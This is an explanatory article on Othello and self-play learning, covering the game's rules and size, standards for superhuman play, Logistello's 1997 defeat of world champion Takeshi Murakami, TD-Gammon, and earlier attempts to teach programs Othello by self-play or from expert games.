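# Self-Play Learning, Superhuman Othello and Board Games as a Measure of AI Progress

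## The game of Othello and the meanings of superhuman play

In self-play, a game program learns by playing against itself many times. In 2017 the company DeepMind used this method to build AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone and then beat a leading program in each. Othello is an obvious next game to try because it has simple rules, a world championship dating from 1977 and strong conventional programs to play against. It is also small enough for people to work on without a company's computers.

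Does self-play from the rules alone produce superhuman Othello, meaning play that reliably beats the best humans, and what resources does it require? What would success have shown? Logistello, a program built on older methods, beat the world champion in 1997, so people already knew that a machine could win before AlphaZero's method existed.

### Rules and size

Two players, Black and White, place discs one at a time on an eight-by-eight board. They share 64 discs, each black on one side and white on the other. The columns are labelled a to h from left to right, and the rows 1 to 8 from top to bottom. The game starts with four discs in the centre, white on d4 and e5 and black on e4 and d5. Black moves first.

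A player moves by placing a disc on an empty square so that one or more opposing discs lie in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between it and another of the player's discs. The player must flip every disc caught this way. Players must move if they can flip at least one disc, and otherwise they pass. Play stops when neither side can move, usually with the board full, and the side with more discs wins.

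*Othello* (Rose, 2005), a manual by the 2001 world champion, illustrates the rules with a short opening. Black starts at f5. The white disc on e5 is now between two black discs, so it turns black, and Black leads four discs to one. White plays f6, which flips e5 back to white along a diagonal and leaves each side with three discs. Black plays e6, directly below e5, flips that disc again and leads five to two. White then plays f4, which flips two discs in two directions and gives White a lead of five to three. Two moves later White flips e5 again, its fourth change of colour in six moves.

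A full game fills the 60 empty squares, so it lasts about 60 moves, counting each player's move as one. The usual estimate is ten legal moves per turn. In *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program*, Rosenbloom (1982) found an average of 9.9 over the first 46 moves of a game that his program, Iago, played against itself.

Othello has about 10²⁸ possible positions, according to *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023), an estimate that goes back to a 1994 thesis by Victor Allis. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still gives the same number, and gives 10⁷¹ for shogi. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) gives about 10¹² for Connect Four. The table compares these figures with standard estimates for chess and Go.

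| Game | Legal moves in a typical position | Length in moves | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | at most 7 | up to 42 | 10¹² |
| Othello | 10 | about 60 | 10²⁸ |
| Chess | 35 | about 70 | 10⁴⁴ |
| Shogi | 92 | about 115 | 10⁷¹ |
| Go (19×19) | 250 | about 210 | 10¹⁷⁰ |

By these rough estimates, Othello has about 10¹⁶ times as many positions as Connect Four, and chess has about 10¹⁶ times as many as Othello. Othello has even more possible games than positions, because many different orders of moves lead to the same board. Takizawa estimates 10⁵⁸ games, based on ten choices per move and an average game of 58 moves. No program can list them all. But fewer possibilities remain as the board fills, and conventional programs calculate the last 20 to 30 moves exactly. A program with enough computing time therefore doesn't need learned judgment for the last third of the game or more.

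### Why people misread the board

A chess move usually shifts one piece and a Go move adds one stone, but an Othello move can flip up to 18 discs in as many as eight directions. Murakami (2000), who won the world title in 1996 and 1998 and lost to Logistello in between, says in *Othello* that this makes future positions hard for humans to picture. He puts the human limit at 10 to 15 moves ahead.

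Top human players can make mistakes even with only five moves left. At the 1996 World Championship, David Shaman, a former world champion, faced a position with five empty squares and four legal moves. One of the four won, two drew and one lost, which any computer could work out instantly. Shaman thought for several minutes and chose a drawing move, finishing 32–32 when he could have won 33–31. Murakami does not call this a blunder because he thinks most experienced players, himself included, would have made the same mistake.

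The disc count during a game is a poor guide to who is winning. Rosenbloom describes a game from a 1981 computer tournament in which Iago faced a program named The Moor. After 30 moves The Moor led 32–2, but it lost 51–13. Its discs were open to recapture, and it had almost no mobility, which is the Othello term for freedom of choice among moves. A player who owns nearly all the discs has few enemy discs left to trap and therefore few legal moves, and the opponent can arrange for those few to be bad.

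Rose shows the mechanism on a smaller scale. A novice playing White flips seven discs with one move on the left edge. Black makes a quiet reply next to it, leaving White only one legal move, b2, which is diagonally beside the corner and lets Black take the corner. Neither player can flip a corner disc, because no line has squares on both sides of it. Discs anchored to the corner often become just as safe. Players call such discs stable, and a lead in them is a real advantage.

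Having fewer discs is not always better. Rosenbloom reproduces a position in which Black has 7 discs to White's 39 but only two legal moves, both of which give White a corner. A player can also give up all four corners and still win, as Murakami did, 35–29, in the deciding game of his 1996 semifinal.

### Search, evaluation, policy and value

Programs handle this with two tools. One is search, which tries each legal move, each reply, and each answer to that reply. With ten legal moves in each position, looking four moves ahead produces 10,000 positions, about as many as Iago could examine in its allotted time. Iago nevertheless reached an average depth of 6.3 moves because it used alpha-beta search, the classical method, which skips lines that cannot change the choice of move.

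Until late in the game, no search reaches the final position, so the program must evaluate the boards at which the search stops. The evaluation is a single number for how good a position is for one side. If it is bad, the program can search well and still play badly. An early version of Iago gave each square a fixed value and added up the values, taking no account of mobility. In a 1980 tournament it lost 43–21 to the reigning human world champion, Hiroshi Inoue, who at one stage made six moves in a row while Iago had no legal move.

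The British Othello Federation's *Frontiers and walls* gives a modern example. WZebra, a conventional Othello program, looked 20 moves ahead from a common opening position and rated it +1.73 for White, which is a forecast that White will win by about 33–31. WZebra calculates this rating by searching lines of play and evaluating the position at the end of each one.

AlphaZero-style programs instead evaluate a position with a value from −1, a certain loss, to +1, a certain win. This value estimates the result and ignores the margin, so a certain win counts as +1 whether it is by two discs or forty. The programs also have a policy, which gives each legal move a probability before any search begins. In the Othello program OLIVAW, the policy steers the search towards promising moves, and the value is used to evaluate the positions the search reaches (Norelli and Panconesi, 2021).

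OLIVAW's policy and value network is reportedly a rather weak player by itself. Search makes it strong, and the amount of search matters a great deal. When OLIVAW searched up to 10,000 positions per move against the same trained network searching 400, it won all ten games. A claim about a program's strength is therefore incomplete without the search budget.

### Four standards of strength

"Superhuman" can refer to several achievements, and a program may manage one without the others. The traditional test is a match against a player at or near the top of the rankings, under serious playing conditions and with enough games to separate skill from luck. OLIVAW played Michele Borassi, a former world champion, in 2019, with 30 minutes a side for each game as in the world championship. It lost 2–1, and Norelli and Panconesi concluded that their program was "not yet superhuman". The playing conditions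 were serious enough for the traditional test, but the match had too few games to separate skill from luck.

A match against a strong program is far easier to arrange, since programs can play hundreds of games without a break. The usual opponent in Othello is Edax, an open-source program whose strength depends on the depth of its search, so a result against it means little unless the depth is reported. The choice of openings also matters, because Edax always answers the same position with the same move. When Norelli and Panconesi first tested OLIVAW against Edax, the two programs kept playing the same game. They fixed this by starting each game with an eight-move sequence drawn at random from a list of 10,784 roughly balanced ones. As a further safeguard, Boige and colleagues play every opening twice in their own matches, with the sides exchanged.

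Such a victory is evidence of superhuman play only if the losing program can itself beat the best humans. Norelli and Panconesi rely on the opinion of accomplished players that Edax at depth 10 is at least as strong as the best humans. That is plausible, but it isn't a measurement. Results between programs can also be inconsistent. In the OLIVAW tournament, the version with the largest search finished first, with 56.5 points to 54.5 for Edax at depth 10, but lost its ten-game series against Edax at that depth 5.5 to 4.5. Boige and colleagues object more generally that head-to-head matches, and the Elo ratings that turn game results into a scale of relative strength, compare a program with one particular set of opponents and provide no absolute reference.

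Perfect play would be an absolute reference. A perfect player never makes a move that worsens its theoretical result, which is the result that follows if neither side makes another mistake. Testing for perfect play requires a perfect solver, a program that computes the theoretical result of any position. Connect Four has one that usually takes less than a tenth of a second. Boige and colleagues start games from 406 openings whose theoretical results they know, have the learned program play against the solver, and count how often the learned program finishes with a worse result than the opening allowed.

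They found no comparably practical solver for Othello, even though Takizawa had proved in 2023 that the game is a draw. Takizawa's program never loses from the starting position, but it isn't guaranteed to punish an opponent's blunder, so it may draw a position it could have won. Takizawa proposed the name "semi-strong solving" for a stricter standard, which requires a program to always make the best move. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) applies that standard to a smaller 6×6 Othello board.

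A program can be superhuman without playing perfectly, since it can beat every human while making errors that no human can exploit. Perfect play also doesn't guarantee beating every human, because a perfect player cannot force a win from a drawn starting position, and a careful human might hold it to a draw.

The hardest standard for a merely strong program to meet is withstanding an opponent who looks for its weaknesses. This tests the program's worst case, whereas matches and ratings measure its average results against opponents who are trying to play well. The tester must be able to study the program at leisure and play it as often as they like, and may even train another program solely to beat it, while the program under test stays unchanged. The program fails if the tester finds a single winning method that works repeatedly.

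Without random openings, anyone who found one winning game against Edax at a fixed search depth could replay it forever, and Edax's rating from ordinary play would not reveal this weakness. Perfect play rules out such a weakness, because no opponent can push a perfect player below the theoretical result, but beating a champion does not.

### How much a short match can prove

A player who wins 60 per cent of games against an opponent, ignoring draws, loses a best-of-three match about 35 per cent of the time. The player can lose the first two games, with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or split the first two and lose the third, with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.192, for a total of 0.352.

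OLIVAW's 2–1 defeat by Borassi is weak evidence that it was the worse player. A program with a 60 per cent chance of winning each game would lose by exactly that score 19 per cent of the time, and one with a 40 per cent chance would do so 29 per cent of the time, so the result favours the weaker program by odds of only three to two.

The stronger player is more likely to win a longer match, but the odds improve slowly. A player who wins 60 per cent of games still loses a best-of-seven match 29 per cent of the time. Over 100 games, that player's chance of winning fewer than half is below 2 per cent. A short match can still be strong evidence if the score is lopsided. Logistello won all six games of its 1997 match, which a given player would do against an equal opponent only once in 64 matches on average. A player with a true winning rate below about 61 per cent would win all six less than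 5 per cent of the time.

The arithmetic is valid only if each game is an independent trial. If each program always chooses the same move in a given position, 100 games between them from the usual start can all be identical and provide no more evidence than one game.

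## Logistello beats the Othello world champion in 1997

Othello programs first played champions in 1980. The Moor won one game of a six-game match against Hiroshi Inoue, then world champion. In June that year, Inoue and the American champion, Jonathan Cerf, entered a tournament with six programs. Both men beat Iago, which finished fifth, but each lost a game to another program.

### Iago and BILL

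Paul Rosenbloom, who wrote Iago at Carnegie Mellon University, had played only about ten games of Othello before he started, all against a very poor program. In *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program*, he explains that the game appealed to him as a research subject because beginners can learn the rules and enjoy it at once, but playing well requires dealing with a great deal of complexity. He also wanted to show that standard game-playing techniques, which researchers had developed mostly on checkers and chess, would produce a strong program in a different game, since this would be evidence that the techniques worked in general.

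After the 1980 defeats Rosenbloom replaced Iago's fixed square values with four measures, each on a scale from −1,000 to 1,000. For a position at move number *m*, the evaluation was:

(312 + 6.24*m*) × edge stability + 36 × interior stability + *c* × current mobility + 99 × potential mobility

The weight *c* was 50 + 2*m* up to move 25 and 75 + *m* after that. At move 30, the weights were 499 for edge stability and 105 for current mobility, so a lead on the edges counted nearly five times as much as an equal lead in available moves. Rosenbloom based his first weights on opinions about what mattered. He then made a few variants, had them play each other and kept the best one, so games between versions of the same program already had a small part in the design in 1981.

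The new Iago won all eight games it played at a tournament for programs in Santa Cruz in January 1981, against a field of twenty. One win was lucky, because Aldaron had a certain 34–30 victory until it made a mistake at move 59. Iago ran on a mainframe, but the programs in second to seventh place all ran on microcomputers, so Rosenbloom concluded that computing power was not the main reason for success.

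Cerf, by then world champion, wrote that the top programs from Santa Cruz were "now equal (if not superior) to the best human players". But he declined to play Iago, saying that his schedule was full and that he meant to keep it that way, so Rosenbloom had to compare Iago's choices with the moves in Cerf's two title games against Takuya Mimura. Excluding two moves that Iago badly misjudged, it agreed with the players about half the time up to move 45. Rosenbloom admits that this is hard to interpret, because a program better than both players would also disagree with them. The claim of "world-championship level" in his paper's title is based mainly on Cerf's opinion and on victories over other programs.

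BILL, which Kai-Fu Lee and Sanjoy Mahajan described in 1990, used weights learned from games rather than chosen by people. *Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Othello* (Leouski, 1995) lists among Iago's weaknesses that its weights were picked by hand and that it added up measures as if they were independent. Lee and Mahajan instead used a statistical method to estimate the probability of winning from the measures and the relations between pairs of them. They fitted a separate function for each move from the 25th to the 48th, using 3,000 games that an earlier version of BILL had produced. Tables calculated in advance let the program recognise hundreds of thousands of disc arrangements almost instantly.

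BILL completely surpassed Iago. Leouski objects that BILL's evaluation could only be as good as the games it was trained on. This limits any program that learns from a fixed collection of games, though a stronger program can always generate a better collection for its successor.

### Over a million weights

Michael Buro began experimenting with statistical evaluation in 1991, developed Logistello during his doctorate, and continued the work at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton. His survey of the program, *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning* (Buro, 2000), lists stable discs, mobility and parity as the most important features of an Othello position. Parity concerns who will make the last move, on the whole board or in one empty region. The player who moves last gains discs that the opponent cannot flip back.

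For the final version, Buro chose eleven shapes on the board, including rows, diagonals and blocks of squares in the corners, and gave each a table of weights instead of writing formulas for mobility or stability. One shape is the three-by-three block in a corner. Each of its nine squares can be white, empty or black, so the block has 3⁹ = 19,683 possible arrangements, and the table has an entry for each. To find the right entry, the program reads the nine squares as a base-three number, with white as 0, empty as 1 and black as 2. An empty corner is 111111111, or 9,841 in decimal.

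Buro illustrates the method with four entries from this table: 1.2, 0.3, −1.0 and −2.5. Suppose these are the weights for the four corners of a position, and positive numbers favour Black. The corners together contribute

1.2 + 0.3 − 1.0 − 2.5 = −2.0,

which is an advantage for White. If a move by Black changes only the last corner, and the new arrangement there has a weight of 0.3, the total becomes +0.8. The program treats the other shapes in the same way. Counting every place where a shape fits on the board, a full evaluation is the sum of 46 table entries and one parity term. It needs no multiplication, which makes it very fast.

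The same arrangement can be worth more at one stage of the game than at another, so Logistello has separate weights for 13 stages, about 1.2 million in total. Buro fitted them to several million positions from games the program had played against itself. Each position's label was either its true result under best play or an approximation of it. He used linear regression to find the weights that gave the smallest total squared error. For example, if a position's label is +4 and its weights add up to −2, the error is 6, and the position adds 36 to the total.

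Fitting all the weights together improved Logistello's play. An earlier version estimated the value of each arrangement separately, even though the shapes overlap and one advantage can show up in several of them. Buro played the two versions against each other in a series of 140-game tournaments. When both searched the same number of moves ahead, the older one won 26 to 35 per cent of the time. He estimates that the gain equals searching about two moves further or using a computer ten times as fast. The new version used the same shapes and training positions, and it did better without the separate mobility measures Buro had given its predecessor.

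### Search, openings and endgames

Ordinary alpha-beta search skips a line only when it can prove that the line doesn't matter. Buro's addition, ProbCut, also skips lines that are unlikely to matter. It relies on shallow searches, which usually predict the results of deeper ones well. The first version used a search four moves deep to predict the result of a search eight moves deep, and Buro used regression to measure how far off such predictions tend to be.

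For example, Logistello may already have a move worth +2 when a quick search predicts a value of −7 for an alternative. If the standard error of such predictions is 4, the shortfall of 9 is more than 1.5 times the standard error, so the program drops the alternative and spends the time elsewhere. If the errors follow a normal distribution, as Buro assumed, the risk of wrongly rejecting a line at this cutoff is at most about 7 per cent. With ProbCut, Logistello won 74 per cent of a 70-game tournament against the version without it. A later refinement, which made such checks at several depths, looked five to seven moves further along selected lines than full-width search and was as strong with a twenty-fifth of the time.

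Logistello's opening book was a tree of the games played so far, each ending in its actual result. At every position in the tree, the program also evaluated the moves that nobody had tried and added the best of them. By working backwards from the ends of the tree, it could find a promising new move wherever an old one had led to a loss. Buro writes in *LOGISTELLO* that the book held about 23,000 games and that several machines worked on it all day. Murakami writes that this produced many effective openings that human players had overlooked or dismissed.

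In the endgame, the program calculated outcomes instead of estimating them. With 26 to 22 squares empty, it could determine whether a position was a win, a draw or a loss, and one or two moves later it could calculate the exact score. Iago had reached that point only about 15 moves from the end.

### Six games in Princeton

Twelve years after Cerf declined to play Iago, Hans Berliner, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon, wrote in the magazine *Byte* that human Othello players were refusing all computer challenges because they sensed defeat. Murakami was insulted and wrote to Berliner, offering to play anyone, "living or otherwise". Berliner couldn't find sponsors, but Buro accepted the offer in 1995. Murakami won the world title the following year. Some players in Japan urged him to withdraw because they feared that if he lost, people would conclude that Othello was as simple as it looks.

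On 31 July 1997, Logistello won two 30-minute rehearsal games over the internet against Tetsuya Nakajima, who had just won the Meijin, a major Japanese title (*Tetsuya Nakajima vs. Logistello* (1997)). The match with Murakami ran from 4 to 7 August at the NEC Research Institute, three months after IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov.

The conditions were generous to Murakami. Under the *Match Rules*, each player had two hours per game, four times the world championship allowance, and the players alternated colours. They played on an ordinary board, and Buro placed and flipped the discs for Logistello. If Buro made a mistake and didn't correct it before pressing the clock, Murakami received five extra minutes. Buro had also published the program's methods and hundreds of its games, so Murakami could prepare, whereas Kasparov had almost nothing to study before playing Deep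 Blue. The prize was $4,000, compared with $1.1 million for the chess match, according to *Frequently asked questions about the match*.

Logistello ran on a PC with a Pentium Pro processor. Buro's survey gives the processor's speed as 200 MHz, while *About the players*, a page from the time of the match, gives 233 MHz. At 200 MHz, the program examined about 160,000 positions a second in the middle of a game, compared with more than 200 million a second for Deep Blue.

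Logistello won the first two games 48–16 and the third 38–26, as Althoefer (1997) reported in *Othello man machine match* during the match. It won the fourth 55–9, and Murakami writes that no human had ever beaten him so completely. In the fifth, Murakami made the 35th move believing that he was a little behind. With 25 squares still empty, Logistello searched for about three minutes and found a reply that guaranteed it a win by at least 34–30 unless the program malfunctioned. Murakami came closest in the sixth game, which he lost 37–27.

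Buro writes that Logistello was never in trouble during the match. Murakami thought that Kasparov could have beaten Deep Blue by playing at his best, but that he himself would have lost to Logistello even if he had been ten times stronger. During the games he looked ahead along a few lines, while the program checked every line to 14 moves and promising ones to 22. The winning margins and the modest computer also suggest that Logistello was the stronger player.

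### Human design and learned numbers

The match page states that Logistello "taught itself to play Othello". That is true of most of its numbers but not of its design.

| Part of the program | What Buro designed | What came from data |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Eleven shapes, 13 stages, a parity term | About 1.2 million weights |
| Selective search | The rule for predicting a deep search from a shallow one | The accuracy of the predictions, and the cutoff, from test games |
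| Opening book | The method for growing the tree | The moves and their evaluations |
| Endgame | An exhaustive search with shortcuts | Nothing, since the program calculates the result |

Humans contributed general knowledge about Othello rather than advice on particular moves. Choosing shapes that cover the edges and corners requires knowing that those areas matter, and Buro settled on his set of shapes after many experiments. He left the choice of openings to the program because, by his own account, he was a lousy player. Deep Blue's team, by contrast, had chess experts to help with its openings and evaluation.

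Logistello learned mostly from its own games, so it already used self-play in the broad sense. However, its later versions built on a first evaluation function with a handful of features whose weights Buro set by hand, so it did not start from the rules alone. Buro also planned the improvements as separate steps. In April 1997 he recalculated the whole opening book with the new evaluation function, and in July he corrected games in the book and generated rare positions to fill gaps in the tables (Buro).

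Norelli and Panconesi describe the evaluation functions of conventional Othello engines as handcrafted and based on human knowledge. For Logistello, this is fair for the shapes, meaning the groups of squares it evaluates together, but not for the weights, which were learned. Buro considered Logistello the second breakthrough for machine learning in games, after the backgammon program TD-Gammon. Logistello differs only in degree from a program that learns from the rules alone, mainly because people chose its shapes.

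### Othello after the match

Logistello won all 22 of its games in its last computer tournament, in October 1997, and was then retired. In 2001 Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist who had written a champion checkers program, listed Othello with checkers and Scrabble as games in which programs exceeded the best humans (Schaeffer, *A Gamut of Games*). Researchers would have learned very little from another victory over a champion. Buro was already looking to chess, where matching the champion had taken hardware equal to about 2,000 ordinary PCs, and to Go, where amateurs still beat the best programs easily. The remaining question in Othello was how much of the human design a program could do without.

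Today's conventional engines have kept most of Logistello's design. Edax and the newer open-source program Egaroucid still combine tables of disc patterns with selective alpha-beta search. Their main additions are faster code, better-tuned weights and searches that use many processor cores. According to Norelli and Panconesi, such engines examine hundreds of millions of positions per move in the middle of the game. Top players use them to train and to analyse their own games.

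## Programs that taught themselves backgammon and Othello before AlphaZero

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program in the 1950s that improved partly by playing against itself. It scored a position by adding up weighted features that Samuel had chosen, and it adjusted the weights to bring this quick score closer to the score from searching ahead. *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (Pollack and Blair, 1998) reports that researchers later gave up on such systems because they did not scale and represented what they learned poorly. Programs that practised alone also tended to develop odd strategies that looked clever but failed against experts. Pollack and Blair could name only one self-taught program that had started from very little and become very good, the backgammon program TD-Gammon.

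### TD-Gammon

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers in opposite directions along a track. A player can hit an opponent's checker that stands alone and send it back to the start. A win is worth one point, or two if the loser has not yet taken any checkers off the board, and the players can also agree to double the stakes. There are 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal ways to play each, so every extra move of search multiplies the number of positions by several hundred, compared with ten in Othello. Programs could not search deeply, so they needed to judge positions well.

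Gerald Tesauro, also of IBM, had already trained a neural network called Neurogammon on recorded expert games. It won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. He then wanted to find out how far a similar network could get without learning from experts, as he explains in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995).

The first version of the new network took as input the numbers of White and Black checkers at each location. These fed a layer of up to 40 hidden units, each of which computed a weighted sum and squashed it into the range from 0 to 1. Four outputs estimated the chances of an ordinary or a double win for each side. The program evaluated the position after every legal move and played the move that led to the best position. The network was tiny by later standards. A similar one that Pollack and Blair built with 20 hidden units had 3,980 weights, while Logistello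 had 1.2 million.

The training method, temporal-difference (TD) learning, corrects each estimate using the next one. After move *t*, the program changes its weights *w* by

wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ,

where Y is the network's estimate, α is a small step size and the sum runs over all positions *k* from the first to the current one. The gradient ∇Yₖ records how much the estimate for position *k* would move if each weight changed slightly. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly a surprise now also corrects the estimates for earlier positions.

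The arithmetic is easier to follow if the program stores a separate value for each position, as in the one-step rule in *Q-learning adaptations in the game Othello* (Krol and van Brandenburg, 2020). Suppose the program values a position at +0.20 and the next one at +0.50 for the same player. The error is 0.30, so with α = 0.1 the first value rises by 0.03 to +0.23. If λ is 0.5, the previous position's value rises by half as much, 0.015, and the one before that by 0.0075. Suppose instead that the last position before the end is valued at +0.80 and the player loses. The true result is −1, so the error is −1.80 and the value drops to +0.62. A network makes the same kind of correction through its shared weights, so the values of similar positions change too.

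Only the last correction uses the actual result of the game. Each earlier correction moves one guess towards another, so accurate information takes many games to spread back from the end to earlier positions.

Tesauro started the network with random weights, so at first both sides played at random, and games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. The network still learned to hit the opponent and protect its own checkers within a few thousand games, though subtler ideas took tens of thousands. After 200,000 games, the best network with only the raw board as input played at a strong intermediate level, about as well as Neurogammon.

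That was as far as zero-knowledge learning went in these experiments. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's handmade inputs, which described expert concepts such as the strength of a blockade, and this is the program that became famous. From version 2.0 it also had a two-move search. Its results against leading players, including the former world champions Bill Robertie and Paul Magriel, were:

| Version | Opponents | Games | Net points | Points per game |
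|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Robertie, Magriel and Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | Leading players at the World Cup | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 (by 1995) | Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

TD-Gammon lost all three series, so these scores don't meet the match standard for superhuman play, but they do show that it was close to the best humans. Robertie thought TD-Gammon 2.1 would be the favourite against anyone over a long session because it never got tired or careless. Dice make small differences in skill hard to measure. An older program, BKG, won a short match against the world champion in 1979, although Robertie later estimated that it would lose 0.3 to 0.4 points per game against world-class players.

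Experts also changed how they played. For 30 years, nearly all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by advancing a single checker to a square where the opponent could easily hit it. TD-Gammon instead split its two rearmost checkers. Its rollouts, in which it played a position to the end thousands of times with different dice, favored the split. This evidence was a little circular because TD-Gammon was playing both sides, but the split then did well in tournaments and the old move virtually disappeared from them.

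### Why backgammon was a favourable case

A program that always starts from the same position and always makes the move it rates highest can keep playing much the same game. It may settle on a terrible strategy that holds up in self-play because it never reaches the positions that would expose the flaw. Researchers had seen this happen in checkers and Go. Backgammon's dice keep producing new positions, so TD-Gammon explored widely even though it always chose its highest-rated move.

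Tesauro's second reason is that dice make the correct values smoother. A backgammon position can have any winning chance between 0 and 100 per cent under best play, and a small change in the position usually changes that chance only a little. An Othello position is a win, a draw or a loss, and a single disc can decide which. In Shaman's 1996 ending, four legal moves led to three different results. A function with jumps like these is much harder for a network to fit.

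Simple rules also work fairly well in backgammon. TD-Gammon's network first learned a plain weighted sum that penalized lone checkers and rewarded blocked points, regardless of the rest of the board. That sum alone played better than a typical human beginner, and the network could refine it from there. Tesauro doubted that this would work in chess or Go, where a piece's worth depends heavily on the pieces around it. The failure of Iago's fixed square values suggests that Othello is closer to chess in this respect.

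Every Othello move fills a square, so the game has to end. This avoids one of the problems that worried Tesauro. In some games without dice, two random players can repeat the same positions forever, and the network never receives a result to learn from.

Pollack and Blair went further and argued that backgammon itself contributed more to TD-Gammon's success than TD learning did. Their first champion was a backgammon network whose weights were all zero. They added random noise to the weights to make a challenger, then had the two play a few games. If the challenger won at least three out of four, they moved the champion's weights 5 per cent of the way towards the challenger's. Later they required five wins out of six, then seven out of eight. The method used neither gradients nor temporal differences. After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40 per cent of its games against Pubeval, a moderately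 good program that Tesauro had trained on experts' preferences.

This crude method was unreliable. When Pollack and Blair repeated the run ten times with the same schedule, only one of the ten players was competitive. All ten were competitive once the experimenters waited for challengers to succeed often enough before making the test harder. Their comparison was with Tesauro's early networks, not the later program that nearly matched Robertie. Even so, TD-Gammon is hard to see as proof of a general method if random changes could achieve a good part of the same result.

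Pollack and Blair think self-play worked in backgammon because the outcome of a game stays uncertain for so long. In their network's games against itself, each side's chance of winning typically remained between about 15 and 85 per cent for as long as the two sides' checkers could still block or hit each other, so the network could learn from almost every move. In many other games, an early blunder decides the result, and the remaining moves teach the program very little. Backgammon also has no draws. In games that have them, such as Othello, a program playing itself can stop improving by steering every game towards a draw.

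### Attempts on Othello

The obvious way to add the missing randomness was to start from random positions or sometimes choose a move other than the one rated best. In 1994 Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski applied TD learning to Go on a nine-by-nine board. Their network had fewer than 500 weights, and after 3,000 games it could beat a commercial program set to a low level. They built features of Go into the network's structure, which worked far better than self-play with a general-purpose network. Tesauro reports that Jean-François Isabelle trained an Othello network by TD self-play with added noise, and that it convincingly beat a conventional program of "intermediate-advanced" strength.

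In *What a Neural Network Can Learn about Othello* (1996), Anton Leouski and Paul Utgoff used the board's symmetry to divide it into eight matching triangles, so a network need not learn about each corner separately. The most advanced of their three networks learned which squares are valuable and some patterns related to mobility, which Rosenbloom had added to Iago by hand. More than ten years after Logistello was retired, van Eck and van Wezel's *Application of reinforcement learning to the game of Othello* (2008) described programs trained without expert knowledge that beat players using basic strategies.

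Pollack and Blair trained a backgammon network both against itself and against fixed opponents. Against a weak fixed opponent, the network learned quickly and then slowed down. Against a strong one, it learned very slowly at first because it almost never won. It learned better by playing itself, since its opponent was always about the right strength.

Van der Ree and Wiering (2013), in *Reinforcement learning in the game of Othello*, compared self-play with other training for three learning methods: TD learning, and the related methods Q-learning and Sarsa, which estimate the value of moves instead of positions. TD learning did best with self-play. Q-learning and Sarsa did best when they trained against the opponent they would later face in the test, and they outperformed TD learning against the stronger test opponents. The results for self-play are mixed, but a program trained against its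 test opponent may only be learning how that opponent plays.

The level of play was still low. *AlphaZero-Inspired Game Learning* (Scheiermann and Konen, 2022) reports that van der Ree and Wiering used a simple network with 50 hidden units, and that their Q-learning program won 87 per cent of its games against a player that judged positions by which squares each side held, as the early Iago had.

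Other researchers replaced the neural network with tables of disc patterns, called n-tuple networks, which were much like Logistello's tables. Some also replaced TD learning with coevolution, in which a population of programs play one another and the more successful ones produce altered copies. *On Scalability, Generalization, and Hybridization of Coevolutionary Learning* (Szubert, Jaśkowski and Krawiec, 2013) compared TD self-play, evolution, coevolution and mixtures of them on Othello. Most of this work concerned players that looked only one move ahead, which is a sensible way to compare evaluation functions but not to challenge a program like Edax. The best published one-move-ahead player by 2017 combined coevolution with pattern tables.

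### Learning from experts instead

Liskowski, Jaśkowski and Krawiec (2017), in *Learning to Play Othello with Deep Neural Networks*, gave up on self-play and trained a much larger network to predict the moves of human experts. They took 119,339 tournament games from a French database, removed duplicate examples and added every rotation and reflection of the board, which gave them 39 million examples. Their main network had eight convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, as in image recognition. Its input was two eight-by-eight grids, one for each player's discs, and it output a probability for each of the 60 squares without searching ahead.

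The network predicted the expert's move 62.7 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the best earlier method on the same database. It then played 2,000 games against each opponent, using 1,000 openings and taking each side once. It scored 93.2 per cent against the coevolved pattern player. The results against Edax, counting a draw as half a win, were less flattering:

| Edax's search depth | Network's score | How often Edax chose the expert's move |
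|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 59.4% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 34.7% | 55.2% |
| 4 | 19.8% | 59.8% |
| 5 | 10.3% | 59.7% |

Depth 5 is half the depth at which strong players consider Edax a match for the best humans. The network examined one position per move while Edax at depth 5 examined tens of thousands, so the comparison favors Edax, but it shows how much searching mattered. Edax won about nine games in ten at that depth even though its moves matched those of human experts slightly less often than the network's did, so imitating humans better would evidently not have closed the gap.

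Liskowski and colleagues also let Edax, searching to depth 5, choose the moves for one quarter of the game while the network chose the rest. Edax helped more in the later stages, where exact calculation matters more than pattern recognition.

### A better source of training targets

The textbook *Learning to Play* reports that games researchers widely thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate to be useful, and that many students' theses had confirmed this. For Othello, the evidence reasonably supported that view. A temporal-difference (TD) learner adjusted its estimate of a position mostly to match its own estimate of the next position. If the network misjudged both in the same way, the error was zero and it learned nothing until a corrected value arrived from later in the game. Expert moves were better training targets, but the network also learned the experts' mistakes.

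Search can provide better training targets, because a network usually plays better when it looks ahead than when it chooses a move immediately. Suppose a network gives a move a probability of 5 per cent, but a search finds that the opponent has no good reply. The program can then train the network to give that move a higher probability, and the improved network makes the next search better. In *Warm-Start AlphaZero Self-Play Search Enhancements*, Wang, Preuss and Plaat (2020) say that search contributes to training in AlphaZero's self-play loop by providing these improved examples.

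Parts of AlphaZero's method already existed. Samuel had adjusted his weights towards the results of a search, and Buro had used exact endgame results to label Logistello's training positions. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which explores promising moves more often and averages the evaluations it finds, dates from 2006. The self-taught Othello programs described above did not combine MCTS with a network trained on the moves the search selected.

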